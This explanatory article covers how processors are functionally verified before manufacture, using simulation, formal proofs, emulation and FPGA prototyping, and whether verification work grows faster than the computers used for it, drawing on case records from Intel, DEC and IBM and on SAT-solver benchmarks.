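# Simulating and verifying each chip generation on the previous generation's computers

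## How is a chip checked before it is made?

A processor is a piece of silicon with up to hundreds of billions of transistors, tiny switches that together store data and compute. Engineers design it on computers, first as text and later as drawings, and for years they have no physical chip to test. So they use software and special machines to work out how the chip would behave, and compare that behaviour with the specification. This is called functional verification, or simply verification.

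Verification runs on computers built from earlier chips, so a faster generation of processors can shorten the checking of the next one and might bring it to market sooner. But each new chip tends to be larger and more complex than the last, so it needs more checking. If the amount of checking grows as fast as the computers' speed, verification takes as long as it did before.

### From specification to sale

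Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* gives dates for one design, an Intel processor with 42 million transistors that went on sale in November 2000. Such a project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how it connects to the rest of the computer, and its targets for speed, power and area. Designers try out this plan on rough software models, since there is little else to check yet.

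Engineers then write the register-transfer-level (RTL) description, program-like text that specifies what the chip's storage elements and logic do on each tick of its clock. For example, one line might specify that an output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The Pentium 4's RTL description took more than a million lines. Intel's engineers began writing it in late 1996 and had largely finished by mid-1998, apart from bug fixes and changes for speed. Engineers do most functional verification on the RTL description because it is the first complete description of what the chip will do.

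A synthesis program turns the RTL description into a network of logic gates, the small circuits that compute AND, OR and similar operations. Another program then proves that the gates compute the same thing as the RTL, a step called equivalence checking. It pairs each storage element in the RTL with one in the gate network and compares only the logic between storage elements, so it doesn't have to track the chip's behavior over many clock cycles. According to *Moore's Law v. Verification Complexity*, a 2008 IBM lecture by Baumgartner, nearly every chip made that year went through this check.

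In the next step, layout, software places the gates on the silicon and routes the wires between them, producing a set of shapes for a factory to print. Design-rule checks confirm that the factory can print them. Comparing the layout with the circuit diagram confirms that the shapes form the intended circuit, and timing analysis confirms that each signal arrives before the clock tick that needs it. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fault at any stage can send the designers back to an earlier one.

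Tapeout is when the designers send the finished design for manufacture. The Pentium 4 reached it in December 1999, and first silicon, the first chips made from the design, arrived in January 2000. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes testing of first silicon as starting with power, clock and reset, then moving on to software. Intel wanted the first Pentium 4 chips to work well enough to start an operating system, so that the engineers could find subtler faults. They qualified the chip for production ten months after tapeout, which Bentley calls an Intel record for a new design of its type. About three of the four years between the first RTL code and the launch had passed before the factory made any chips.

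### Four ways of checking

Software simulation is the most common method. A program keeps a value for every storage element and piece of logic in the RTL description, and calculates new values for each tick of the new chip's clock (a simulated cycle). A second program, the testbench, supplies inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Engineers write some inputs by hand and generate others at random within set rules. They also record which parts of the design the tests have exercised, though no single measure of this can show that the testing is complete. Simulation needs only ordinary computers and lets engineers inspect any signal, but it is slow. In *GSIM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran XiangShan, a large open-source processor, in a widely used simulator on a desktop computer and got about 900 simulated cycles a second. At that rate, simulating one second of a one-gigahertz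 chip's operation takes about 13 days.

A simulation also covers only the situations that somebody thinks of trying or that come up by chance. For example, a counter with two storage bits should step through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, and it should go to 0 at the next tick whenever its reset input is on. Suppose the designer connects reset to the lower bit but forgets the upper one. An engineer tests reset with the counter at 0 and then at 3, and both tests pass because the counter is at 0 after the next tick. The test at 3 would have passed even with no reset wire, since the counter goes from 3 to 0 anyway. Neither test finds the fault, which appears only when reset is switched on at 1 or 2 and the counter goes to 2 instead of 0.

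Formal verification replaces the trials with a proof. The engineer states a property, here "if reset is on, the next value is 0", and a program checks whether it holds for all four values the counter can store. The program reports that when the counter is at 1 and reset is on, the next value is 2, which breaks the rule. Once the designer fixes the upper bit, the program can prove the property, and nobody needs to test it again until the design changes.

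Random inputs would have exposed the faulty counter within a few ticks, so a proof is hardly necessary there. Proof matters more for designs with far more situations than anyone could try, but it is also harder for them. The state space is the set of all combinations of values that a design's storage elements can hold, and each extra bit doubles it. Three hundred bits have more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. Formal tools avoid listing every state by reasoning about many at once, but they still fail on large designs. Rahman, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification*, judge formal verification most effective on limited parts of a chip with precisely stated properties. A proof also covers only the property someone wrote down, and it holds only under the assumptions they made.

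An emulator is a machine built from special or reprogrammable chips, which engineers configure to imitate the new design. Its circuits operate in parallel, while simulation software works through the design piece by piece. For large chips, an emulator runs at speeds in the megahertz range. At one megahertz, the 13 days of simulation shrink to 17 minutes. That is fast enough for engineers to start an operating system on a chip that does not yet exist, and commercial emulators still offer good tools for tracing faults. However, *ZynqParrot* (2025) mentions prices of up to millions of dollars for commercial systems such as Cadence's Palladium.

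FPGA prototyping uses ordinary FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can rewire after manufacture. Chen and colleagues rank it as faster than emulation, although Rahman and colleagues put both in the megahertz range for large designs. A prototype can connect to real devices and run real software. Pezzarossa and colleagues' students use prototypes this way because a block that passes its own simulations may still fail to work with the rest of the system. However, a prototype exposes few internal signals, so an engineer who sees it fail may have to return to a slower method to find out why.

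### Why errors must come out before manufacture

A factory prints a chip in layers, each through its own mask, a plate that works rather like a stencil. If the logic on the finished chip is wrong, the designers usually have to correct the design, pay for new masks and have the chip made again, which is called a respin. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that a full set of masks costs over $1 million for the 28-nanometre generation of manufacturing, over $10 million for 7-nanometre and approaching $40 million for 3-nanometre. Design costs far more, at over $540 million for a 5-nanometre chip in 2020, according to the US Semiconductor Industry Association. The months lost to a respin probably do more harm than the expense of new masks.

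Nvidia changed a mask for its Blackwell AI processors in 2024. Wong (2024) reported that August that the chips could be delayed by three months or more. Nvidia said it would still ship them in the fourth quarter, at the late end of its announced range (Fortune, 2024). The problem was yield, the share of chips that come out working, rather than a logic error. But fixing a logic error that needs new masks also means sending the chip back through the factory.

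Errors that reach customers cost far more, as Intel learned from its 1993 Pentium processor. The Pentium divided numbers by a faster method than its predecessor used. At each step it took the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder, and looked up the next part of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0, and when a division used one of them, later steps could not correct the error. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) gives the best-known case, in which the chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and returned 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

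In June 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed the first discrepancy in a long calculation about prime numbers. He spent four months ruling out his own program, the software that translated it and other parts of the computer before he was certain the processor was at fault. Intel had already found the bug in its own tests that May or June, and had quietly corrected later chips. After the story reached the press, Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. About a week later Intel offered to replace every faulty chip, and in January it announced a charge of $475 million.

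The bug was easy to miss in testing because it rarely causes an error. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table off the silicon under a microscope. A division reaches a bad entry only after several unlucky intermediate results in a row, so only about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong. A simulation that tried a thousand random divisions a second would take more than three months, on average, to hit an error. Intel blamed a script that dropped five entries while transferring the table. Shirriff does not believe this, because 16 entries were missing, 11 of them harmless, and they follow the pattern of a mistake in the mathematics that defined the table's boundary.

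Intel could not correct the Pentium's error with a software update, because the chip's microcode, its low-level instructions, was stored in permanent memory. Intel's processors since the Pentium Pro of 1995 have accepted small microcode patches. An operating system can also sometimes work around a fault, as happened with another Pentium bug in 1997, but neither remedy works for every error.

On the Pentium 4, Intel applied formal verification to the arithmetic units, where bugs had escaped before, and to the logic that decodes instructions. Bentley credits the proofs with finding about 20 bugs that he believes every other check before manufacture would have missed. One of them, in multiplication, would affect about one random pair of numbers in 5×10<sup>20</sup>. At a thousand tries a second, random simulation would take about 16 billion years to find it. Faster computers would not make random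 simulation a practical way to find such a bug, and Intel found it only because it used proofs instead.

### Faster computers, harder chips

Most checking still consists of running simulated cycles, though, so its speed depends directly on the speed of the computer. A design's verification workload is the total computing needed to check it to its makers' standard. Suppose one processor's workload keeps a company's computers busy for a year, and the company then replaces them with machines twice as fast, built from the finished processor. If the next design has the same workload, checking it takes six months. The next chip then arrives sooner, and speeds up the one after it in turn, as long as checking was what held the design up. If the next design has twice the workload, checking it takes a year, as before. At three times the workload, it takes eighteen months, compared with three years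 on the old computers.

Chipmakers tend to stress the benefits of designing chips on their predecessors. NVIDIA, which uses its Vera processors to design their successors, describes a "continuous feedback loop". Baumgartner was gloomier in 2008, writing that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, that this seems to make verification exponentially harder, and that the "use of today's computers to verify tomorrow's designs" makes the problem worse. But he was not convinced that the workload must grow so fast. A designer who increases the number of copies of a processor core on a chip from two to eight does not have to check the inside of the core eight times.

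## How fast does the work of verification grow as chips grow?

Forecasts that verification work will grow faster than computing power usually start from the state space. A design with *n* storage bits has 2<sup>n</sup> states, so doubling the bits squares the number of states. Ten bits have 1,024 states, and twenty have 1,024 squared, or 1,048,576. Paul Cunningham of Cadence, which sells chip-design software and emulators, applies this to whole chips in Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification's Inflection Point*: "If you double the gate count, you square the state space." This assumes that storage bits increase in step with gates. If the gate count doubles every 18 months, it grows exponentially, and the number of states grows as the exponential of an exponential, which engineers call double-exponential growth.

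No ordinary improvement in computers could keep up with the growth in the number of states. Suppose a design has 100 storage bits and doubles in size every 18 months. After 15 years it has 102,400 bits. Computers that also doubled in speed every 18 months would by then be 1,024 times as fast. Since each added bit doubles the number of states, that speedup would be enough for only 10 more bits, or a design with 110.

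### Foster's 1,024-fold projection

Harry Foster, now chief scientist for verification at Siemens' chip-design software business, concluded in August 2010 that the effort of verifying a large design would rise 1,024-fold. He based this conclusion, in Siemens' *Redefining Verification Performance (Part 2)*, on an industry roadmap that projected a tenfold rise in the number of transistors on a chip between 2008 and 2018.

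Foster did not spell out the calculation, but 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>, so he seems to have used the tenfold growth in transistors as the exponent. This assumes that effort doubles each time a design grows by the size of one 2008 chip. (Strictly, going from one such chip to ten takes nine doublings, a factor of 512.) That unit is arbitrary, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the unit were half a chip, the design would grow from 2 units to 20, and the same rule would give a factor of about 262,000. Counting states would give yet another answer, because a design that grew from 300 storage bits to 3,000 would have 2<sup>2,700</sup> times as many states.

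Foster called his figure a "theoretical maximum" and offered it for the sake of argument, to show that the industry could not afford a thousand times as many verification engineers and would need better methods. Three years later, in the abstract of a talk, Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, stated without qualification that verification effort "grows at a double exponential rate". Bacchini, Moretti and colleagues (2005), in *Is methodology the highway out of verification hell?*, had already written that many people in the industry believed this. They cited the large share of project time that verification took and the number of respins that functional bugs caused. Those figures show that the burden was heavy at the time, but not how fast it was growing.

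Foster made a much milder assumption in the slides of another talk, *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, which suppose that the number of transistors doubles every 18 months and the amount of logic that engineers can verify doubles every two and a half years. Over ten years, transistors increase about 100-fold and verifiable logic 16-fold, so verification falls behind by a factor of about six. That would be a serious problem, but the gap grows far more slowly than a double exponential.

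The industry has avoided a predicted gap like this before. In 1997 SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers, warned that manufacturing productivity was growing by about 40 per cent a year and design productivity by only 20 per cent. At those rates, manufacturing productivity would grow 29-fold in ten years and design productivity 6-fold, leaving designers unable to fill the chips that factories could make. According to Foster, companies never felt the effects. Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* credits better design software and a market in ready-made blocks of logic, which designers could use to fill much of a chip. Foster doubted that the same remedies would be enough for verification.

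### What a simulation costs

Engineers who simulate a chip don't pay by the state. They pay for simulated cycles, so the work is

work = cost of one cycle × number of cycles run.

The computation needed to simulate one cycle is roughly proportional to the amount of active logic, so doubling the active logic about doubles the computation per cycle. The increase in total computation also depends on how many cycles the engineers decide to run. The table shows the effect of doubling the size of a design that needed a year of simulation.

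| Cycles run on the doubled chip | Work | Time on the old computers | Time on computers twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 2 times | 2 years | 1 year |
| Twice as many | 4 times | 4 years | 2 years |
| Four times as many | 8 times | 8 years | 4 years |

Each row fits a different way of choosing tests. The number of cycles might stay the same if the new chip has two copies of the old logic and one set of tests can exercise both at once. It doubles if engineers run a fixed number of cycles for each block of the chip. It roughly quadruples if they run a fixed number for each pair of blocks, to see how the two behave together. For example, 10 blocks make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190.

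Computers that double in speed whenever chips double in size keep up with the work only in the top row. With every doubling, they fall behind by a factor of two in the middle row and four in the bottom row. When chips grow tenfold, the work rises 10-fold, 100-fold or 1,000-fold, depending on the row. Foster's 1,024 is therefore close to the bottom row. To reach it, engineers would have to run about 100 times as many cycles on a chip ten times as large. But the next tenfold increase in chip size would multiply the work by another 1,000 under the bottom row's rule, and by 2<sup>90</sup> under Foster's.

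### Which kinds of growth add work

The number of tests a larger chip needs depends on how its designers use the extra transistors. Baumgartner went through the main uses in his 2008 lecture and found that many of them add few tests.

Copied cores are the clearest case of a chip growing faster than the work of verifying it, since engineers check the inside of a core once. But the copies share memory and connections, so engineers have more interfaces and more simultaneous activity to check. Moving a component onto the chip from elsewhere in the computer adds no verification work overall, because somebody had to check it before. A special unit for encryption or for arithmetic on long lists of numbers is one more component to check, but it may replace software that also needed checking.

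Larger memories also add little verification work. Most of a design works the same way however many entries a memory has, and proof tools can often replace the memory with a rule about what a read must return. One of Baumgartner's examples was IBM's POWER5 processor, which had 276 million transistors and a shared cache, a fast on-chip memory, of 1.92 megabytes. That cache holds about 16 million bits and, at the usual six transistors per bit, would account for roughly a third of the chip's transistors. Doubling the cache would multiply the number of states by 2<sup>16,000,000</sup> but add little work for the engineers. They would have more to do mainly if the larger cache came with a more elaborate scheme for deciding where to keep data.

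Some techniques for making circuits faster add less verification work than they seem to. Designers split a long calculation into stages, duplicate logic, or move storage elements so that signals travel a shorter path between clock ticks. Each of these changes can add storage bits and slow down a proof, but software can often undo them before the proof begins. ABC, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, won the 2008 competition for hardware proof tools largely because it was good at such transformations.

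Other techniques can't be reversed by a general method. In out-of-order execution, a processor runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, but must produce the same results as the original order. In speculative execution, it starts instructions before determining whether the program needs them, and must discard the results if it doesn't. The correctness of such logic depends on interactions among many unfinished instructions, so engineers can't check it one instruction at a time. Baumgartner considered these techniques very hard to verify, but key to further gains in speed. A chip generation that gets its speed this way may need far more checking than would be expected from its transistor count.

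Error correction also adds a lot of work. Bits stored in smaller transistors are more likely to flip at random, so designers add logic that detects and repairs these errors. This logic becomes much more complex as the data get wider and as it must repair more errors at once.

Mainstream processors went from handling 4 bits at a time in 1971 to 64 in 2003. How much this added width increases the work of verification depends on what the circuit does. Arithmetic is much harder to verify than data movement, where engineers can often check each bit in the same way and the work grows no faster than the width.

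### Proving arithmetic on wider numbers

Baumgartner's main example was floating-point arithmetic, in which a number has a sign, a significand and an exponent, like 3.14 × 10<sup>5</sup> but in binary. IBM's processors had a unit that computes A × B + C as a single operation. The example draws on *Automatic Formal Verification of Fused-Multiply-Add FPUs*, in which Jacobi, Weber and colleagues set out to prove that this unit always gives the right answer. They wrote a simple reference version in about 450 lines and compared it with the real design, which took about 15,000.

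A direct comparison was too hard for the proof software because the unit makes two shifts whose distances depend on the inputs. It shifts C to line it up with the product A × B before adding, then shifts the result to remove leading zeros. Jacobi and colleagues therefore divided the problem into cases in which the distances are fixed or nearly so, and proved each case separately.

In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, a significand has 53 bits and the product of two has 106. The cases depend on the exponent of the product minus the exponent of C. If this difference is −55 or less, or 106 or more, the product and C do not overlap and the smaller one affects only the rounding, so all these differences form one case. Of the 160 differences in between, 156 need only one case each because the sum cannot lose many leading digits. For the remaining four (−2, −1, 0 and 1), a subtraction may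 cancel almost any number of leading digits, so each needs 107 cases to cover the possible distances of the final shift. The total is 1 + 156 + 4 × 107 = 585.

For a significand of *p* bits, the same reasoning gives 11*p* + 2 cases. Quadruple precision, a 128-bit format, has a 113-bit significand, so the formula gives 1,245 cases, and Baumgartner's figure is about 1,244. Moving from double to quadruple precision roughly doubles the number of cases, but it squares the number of possible combinations of three inputs, from 2<sup>192</sup> to 2<sup>384</sup>.

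The cases also get harder. Binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing a logical function, could handle all the double-precision cases but were impractical for all the quadruple-precision ones.

Denormal numbers add more work. They are so close to zero that their significands begin with zeros, and a unit that accepts them as inputs needs another variable shift. Splitting on that shift as well multiplies the cases, and Baumgartner put the resulting increase from double to quadruple precision at three orders of magnitude. Doubling the width of one operation thus increased the work far more than quadrupling the number of cores did.

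Later tools have needed fewer cases, at least for easier operations. In *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, Pouarz and Agrawal (2017) proved double-precision addition correct in a few hours with nine cases, using three ranges for each of the two inputs. That count is not directly comparable with 585, because addition alone is simpler than A × B + C. They also tried to verify multiplication with a single proof from inputs to outputs, but failed and had to break it into parts.

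### How engineers keep the work down

Checking parts separately also saves a great deal of simulation. Suppose a chip has 20 blocks of equal size, and each needs a million cycles of its own tests. Running these tests one after another on the whole chip means simulating all 20 blocks for 20 million cycles, or 400 million block-cycles. Simulating each block alone takes only 20 million. Doubling the number of blocks to 40 quadruples the whole-chip total to 1,600 million block-cycles, but only doubles the total for separate blocks to 40 million.

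Companies save more work by reusing blocks that they or a supplier have already checked. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification Fails To Keep Up*, Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys describes verification as moving in phases from single blocks to subsystems, whole chips and finally several chips in one package. But in the same discussion, Andy Nightingale of Arteris, which sells on-chip connections, describes customers whose blocks all pass until the customers connect them and events arrive in an order nobody had tested. Cunningham says the usual block-level methods do not scale to whole chips, where engineers have to run real software instead.

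A proof about one part of a chip needs assumptions about the parts around it. Jacobi and colleagues left the multiplier out of their main proof because the software can't handle multipliers. They replaced it with signals that could take any values meeting two conditions, then proved that the real multiplier always meets both. The main proof therefore covers every output the multiplier could produce, and a separate proof can establish whether it multiplies correctly.

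Their proof also covered just one instruction in an otherwise empty unit, so it could miss faults that arise when instructions overlap. At IBM, Krautz, Paruthi and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic verification of Floating Point Units*, covered overlapping instructions by comparing two copies of the same unit, with one as the reference for the other. The two copies share much of their logic, which makes it much easier for software to show that they agree.

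Engineers can also verify a simpler description of the chip. Baumgartner reported that the number of bugs per line of design text had stayed roughly constant across generations, so a shorter description should contain fewer bugs. Synthesis software can then add the optimisations, and equivalence checking confirms that they have not changed the behaviour. The standard form of this check pairs each storage element in one design with one in the other, so it can't handle optimisations that move or add storage elements. A more general form can, but it has to compare the two designs over many clock cycles, and in 2008 industry was only starting to use it.

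Each of these methods depends on designs that can be divided into independent blocks. In 2008, engineers still divided proofs largely by hand, and designers often let one block rely on subtle details of its neighbours' timing for speed. Baumgartner warned that engineers then sometimes fall back on incomplete checks and accept the risk of gaps.

### Better proof algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the work without any change to the design. Early proof programs kept a list or table of states, which grew with the state space. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking: 10<sup>20</sup> States and Beyond*, used formulas to describe whole sets of states. The formula "the top bit is 1" covers half the states of any design and is the same length whether the design has ten bits or a thousand. A list of 10<sup>20</sup> states, at one byte each, would fill 100 million one-terabyte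 disks.

Many proof tools now rely on SAT solvers. SAT is short for satisfiability. Given a formula of true-or-false variables joined by AND, OR and NOT, the solver looks for values that make the whole formula true, or proves that there are none. For the two-bit counter described earlier, a tool can use the solver to search for a stored value that breaks the reset rule. If the solver finds one, the design has a bug, and if it proves that there is none, the reset works. In the worst case, the time needed is thought to grow exponentially with the number of variables. But *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) points out that in practice solvers have improved by orders of magnitude since about 2000. In a central technique, when a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver works out why and adds a rule that stops it from repeating the mistake.

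*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested how much of this progress came from faster computers. Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 each ran on both a 1999 PC and a 2019 server, with 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number of formulas solved.

| | 1999 PC | 2019 server |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
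| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The three new solvers on the old PC solved 106, 98 and 77 formulas, while the three old solvers on the new server solved 93, 76 and 71. Counting every formula solved by at least one of its three solvers, each group solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The benefit of twenty years of hardware progress also varied widely between solvers, raising one old solver's total from 37 formulas to 93 and another's only from 73 to 76.

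The choice of formulas could have biased the result in either direction. Developers had often used this set to tune their solvers, which favours the new ones. The researchers also avoided the largest recent formulas because the old PC could not have run them, which probably understates the value of new hardware. Not all of the formulas came from chip design. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the computing needed for a given proof can fall a lot without faster chips. It also suggests that better software gains more from faster chips, since the new server let the new solvers solve 97 more formulas and the old solvers only 27 more.

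SAT solvers kept improving after the burst of progress around 2000, though some researchers have claimed that they stopped. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran contest-winning solvers from three decades on identical computers. Newer solvers did better on problem sets from 2002 to 2022. Improvement was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they compete in or organise the contests, and that developers practise on old contest problems.

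Hardware verification tools have also improved. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025) describes a formal verification program that solved 606 of 840 test cases with its own SAT solver and 564 with MiniSat, a well-known solver from the 2000s. The program won the main hardware contests of 2024 and 2025, according to *IC3-Evolve* (2026).

Adding processors mostly saves time and only slightly increases the number of problems solved. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that the best solver on a single core solved 276 problems in that year's SAT Competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The best on 32 cores solved 300 within 1,000 seconds each, and the best on 800 cores solved 301 within 200 seconds each. The 800-core machine thus had a time limit 25 times shorter than the single core's, but up to 32 times as much computing per problem, and it solved 9 per cent more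 problems.

AI systems have recently taken over part of the work of improving solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) had AI agents rewrite existing solvers over 70 rounds, using problems from the 2024 competition. The three best resulting solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 problems, which the agents had not seen. The winner and runner-up, both entered by people, solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The researchers tested each new version on a system of 800 processor nodes, so plentiful computing does contribute something to better algorithms.

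Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI agent write a new solver for each of 189 kinds of problem, at an average cost of $37. On average, these solvers were about five times as fast as the best recent competition winners, even counting the time to check their answers. A solver assembled from more than a hundred prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 competition.

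The gains were smaller on real chip-design tasks. Green and colleagues tested their specialists against ABC on showing that two versions of a circuit are equivalent. On 32 new pairs of circuits from one collection, their specialist was 2.8 times as fast as ABC. It was 1.2 times as fast when its answers were also checked, though ABC's were not. On 16 new pairs from a security-chip project, another specialist was two to three times as fast as ABC on eight but could not handle the other eight, while ABC finished all 16.

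### Why the number of states is a poor measure

A trillion simulated cycles can visit at most a trillion states, or about 2<sup>40</sup>. That is one state in 2<sup>260</sup> for a design with 300 storage bits, and one in 2<sup>560</sup> for a design with 600. Engineers see practically none of the states in either design, and the difference between the two fractions doesn't show how many more cycles the larger design needs. Neil Hand of Siemens says in *Verification's Inflection Point* that for any significant system "you are never going to check everything", and that engineers therefore need tools that help them decide where to look.

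Verification doesn't require seeing most of a chip's possible states. A working chip never enters many of them, and many others differ only in the data in memory, which doesn't affect whether the logic is right. A proof that covers every state treats enormous numbers of them together. IBM's engineers, for example, covered the possible inputs to an arithmetic unit in 585 cases.

Cunningham and Foster have a point, because a larger design usually has more ways for its parts to interact, and some of those interactions will have hidden bugs. Engineers may well need more than twice the work to be as confident in a chip twice the size. The state count is not enough to tell whether they need, say, four times the work or eight, and improved methods could reduce the amount. Better evidence comes from the number of cycles engineers have run on real processors, and from companies such as Intel that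 have measured their own demand for computing.

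## What do the records of individual processors show?

Companies rarely publish how much simulation a processor took. Bentley did so for the Pentium 4, partly because so few such accounts existed to learn from. Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), IBM and the supercomputer maker SiCortex have published partial accounts for other chips.

### How Intel simulated the Pentium 4

The Pentium 4's 42-million-transistor design reused almost nothing from earlier Intel processors. Ten people who had worked on the Pentium Pro did the first planning. Intel hired about 60 more people, mostly new graduates, in 1997 and 1998.

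The Pentium 4 team divided the chip into six clusters of related units and built a separate test environment for each. A cluster model ran much faster than a model of the whole chip, and engineers could start testing it long before the whole-chip model worked. It also gave them more control over the inputs to each cluster. The chip breaks instructions into smaller steps and reorders them, so an engineer who feeds instructions into the whole chip has little control over what reaches the memory logic, or when.

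The simulations ran on ordinary computers. Intel started with IBM workstations and servers and moved mostly to systems built on its own Pentium III, the Pentium 4's predecessor. By the end it had several thousand machines and kept them over 90 per cent busy, day and night. The table shows how fast each type simulated the whole chip, and how long one machine would have needed to simulate one second of the finished 1.5 GHz chip's operation.

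| Computer running the simulation | Simulated cycles per second | Time to simulate one second of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest IBM machines | 0.5–0.6 | 80–95 years |
| Pentium III systems | 3–5 | 10–16 years |
| Pentium 4 systems | about 15 | about 3 years |

A simulation of the Pentium 4 on a Pentium III was 300 to 500 million times slower than the real chip. Replacing the oldest IBM machines with Pentium IIIs made simulation five to ten times faster, and Pentium 4s made it another three to five times faster. But Intel only began adding Pentium 4 systems to its simulation pool around 2001, too late to help with the Pentium 4's own design. They could still speed up the simulation of its successor, unless each simulated cycle of the new chip took three to five times as much computation.

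By tapeout Intel had simulated 238.4 billion cycles over almost three years. A 1 GHz processor runs that many in just under four minutes (Bentley says roughly two), so the first real chips could exceed that total within minutes of being switched on. Most of the simulation came late in the project. Towards the end the machines were running 5 to 6 billion cycles a week, and at that rate the whole total would have taken only 40 to 48 weeks.

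Slow simulation also affected which tests the engineers wrote. They were surprised to find that their suite of over 12,000 test programs exercised less than 10 per cent of the possible paths through the chip's microcode. The engineers had set up memory in the tests to avoid slow operations such as page faults, which occur when a program asks for data that isn't in memory. As Bentley explains, "at 3 Hz, every little bit helps!" When the team changed the tests to include these operations, it found several more bugs. On faster computers, the engineers would have had less reason to avoid these operations.

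Intel also did not test everything it had planned to. The team listed almost 2.5 million conditions inside single units that it wanted the tests to produce, and over 250,000 involving several units. By tapeout the tests had produced almost 90 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second, which left about 250,000 and 60,000 conditions untested. Intel was willing to make the chip after running the 238 billion cycles, but a company with more computing might well have run more. Bentley also reports that verification stayed off the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. If so, faster computers would have let Intel test the Pentium 4 more thoroughly but would not have brought its tapeout forward.

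### How Intel found 7,855 bugs

Intel recorded 7,855 logic bugs before tapeout, or a little under eight for every thousand lines of RTL.

| Method | Bugs found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating clusters | 3,411 | 43% |
| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| Reading the code | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal verification, equivalence checking and other methods | 492 | 6% |

Faster computers speed up simulations, but they didn't help the engineers who found a fifth of the bugs by reading. The cluster models, which needed less computing, also found more bugs than the whole-chip model. Intel required designers to test every change on a cluster model first, so the whole-chip simulations were mostly left with the bugs those tests had missed.

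Some of the verification work came from features that add few transistors. To save power, the Pentium 4 stops the clock in idle parts of the chip under about 350 different conditions. Each condition could fail to save power or could cause a new error, for example if one unit read a signal from another that was switched off. Engineers ran the same tests with the feature on and off and compared the results cycle by cycle. A team of at most five people filed over 200 bugs on power saving. The feature worked in the first chips and saved about 20 watts.

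### Records of other processors

*Logical Verification of the NVAX CPU Chip Design* (Anderson, 1992) describes how DEC checked a processor for its VAX computers. Software generated random test programs, and engineers ran each one both in simulation and on an existing VAX, then compared the contents of memory. The older computers therefore ran the simulations and also produced the correct results to check them against. DEC simulated about a billion cycles on its main whole-chip model, at about 13 cycles per second of processor time, which would take one processor 2.4 years.

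DEC also tried to simulate the operating system starting up, using a more detailed model that ran at half the speed. The engineers saved their progress every 50,000 to 100,000 cycles so they could move the job to any free computer. While the simulation was paused, they replaced a slow search routine in the operating system. They stopped after 25 million cycles, or about six weeks of processor time, with the start-up still incomplete and no bugs found. When the real chips arrived, the operating system was running on them within ten days. Testing on the real chips found 15 bugs that simulation had missed, none of them serious.

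DEC simulated 13 cycles a second in 1992, while Intel simulated only 3 to 5 several years later on Pentium IIIs, which were far faster than DEC's computers. The two companies used different simulation software and may have modelled their chips in different detail. But simulation would slow down like this if chip complexity had grown faster than the speed of the computers used for simulation.

Kantrowitz and Noack's *Functional Verification of a Multiple-issue, Pipelined, Superscalar Alpha Processor* reports that DEC found over 600 bugs in the Alpha 21164 before the first chips were made and eight afterwards. More computing could have caught some of the eight. One was a failure to save data from a cache in certain settings, which a random test found when DEC kept simulating after sending the design to the factory. Another appeared only when three events happened at almost exactly the same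 time. More simulation of the same kind would have missed two others, because the check that should have detected one was broken and the other existed only in the actual circuits, not in the RTL model.

In *I'm Done Simulating; Now What?*, Kantrowitz and Noack also explain how they decided which traps to test. A trap is an event, such as an arithmetic error, that makes a processor interrupt a program. They aimed to test every trap alone and together with every other trap, but did not try to cover every group of three. As with blocks, doubling the number of traps roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

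IBM's early figures show that better tests can greatly reduce the simulation needed. *Test Program Generation for Functional Verification of PowePC Processors in IBM* reports that verifying one processor for the company's RISC System/6000 workstations took 15 billion simulated cycles, on hundreds of computers over a year. IBM then spent about $3 million on a new test generator, two-thirds of it on collecting what its test engineers knew about where bugs are likely. The engineers' knowledge was written down as about 1,000 small programs. For example, an addition whose result is exactly zero is worth testing. Two random 32-bit numbers produce that result only about once in 4 billion tries, but a short program can choose such a pair every time.

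Simulating a 64-bit PowerPC processor with the new generator took a fifth as many cycles as simulating an earlier 32-bit RISC System/6000 processor, and six months instead of fifteen. The first PowerPC chips worked fully. These results were reported by the people who built the generator. The two designs also differed in other ways, so some of the saving may have had other causes. Cutting the cycles to a fifth shortens the schedule as much as using computers that are five times as fast.

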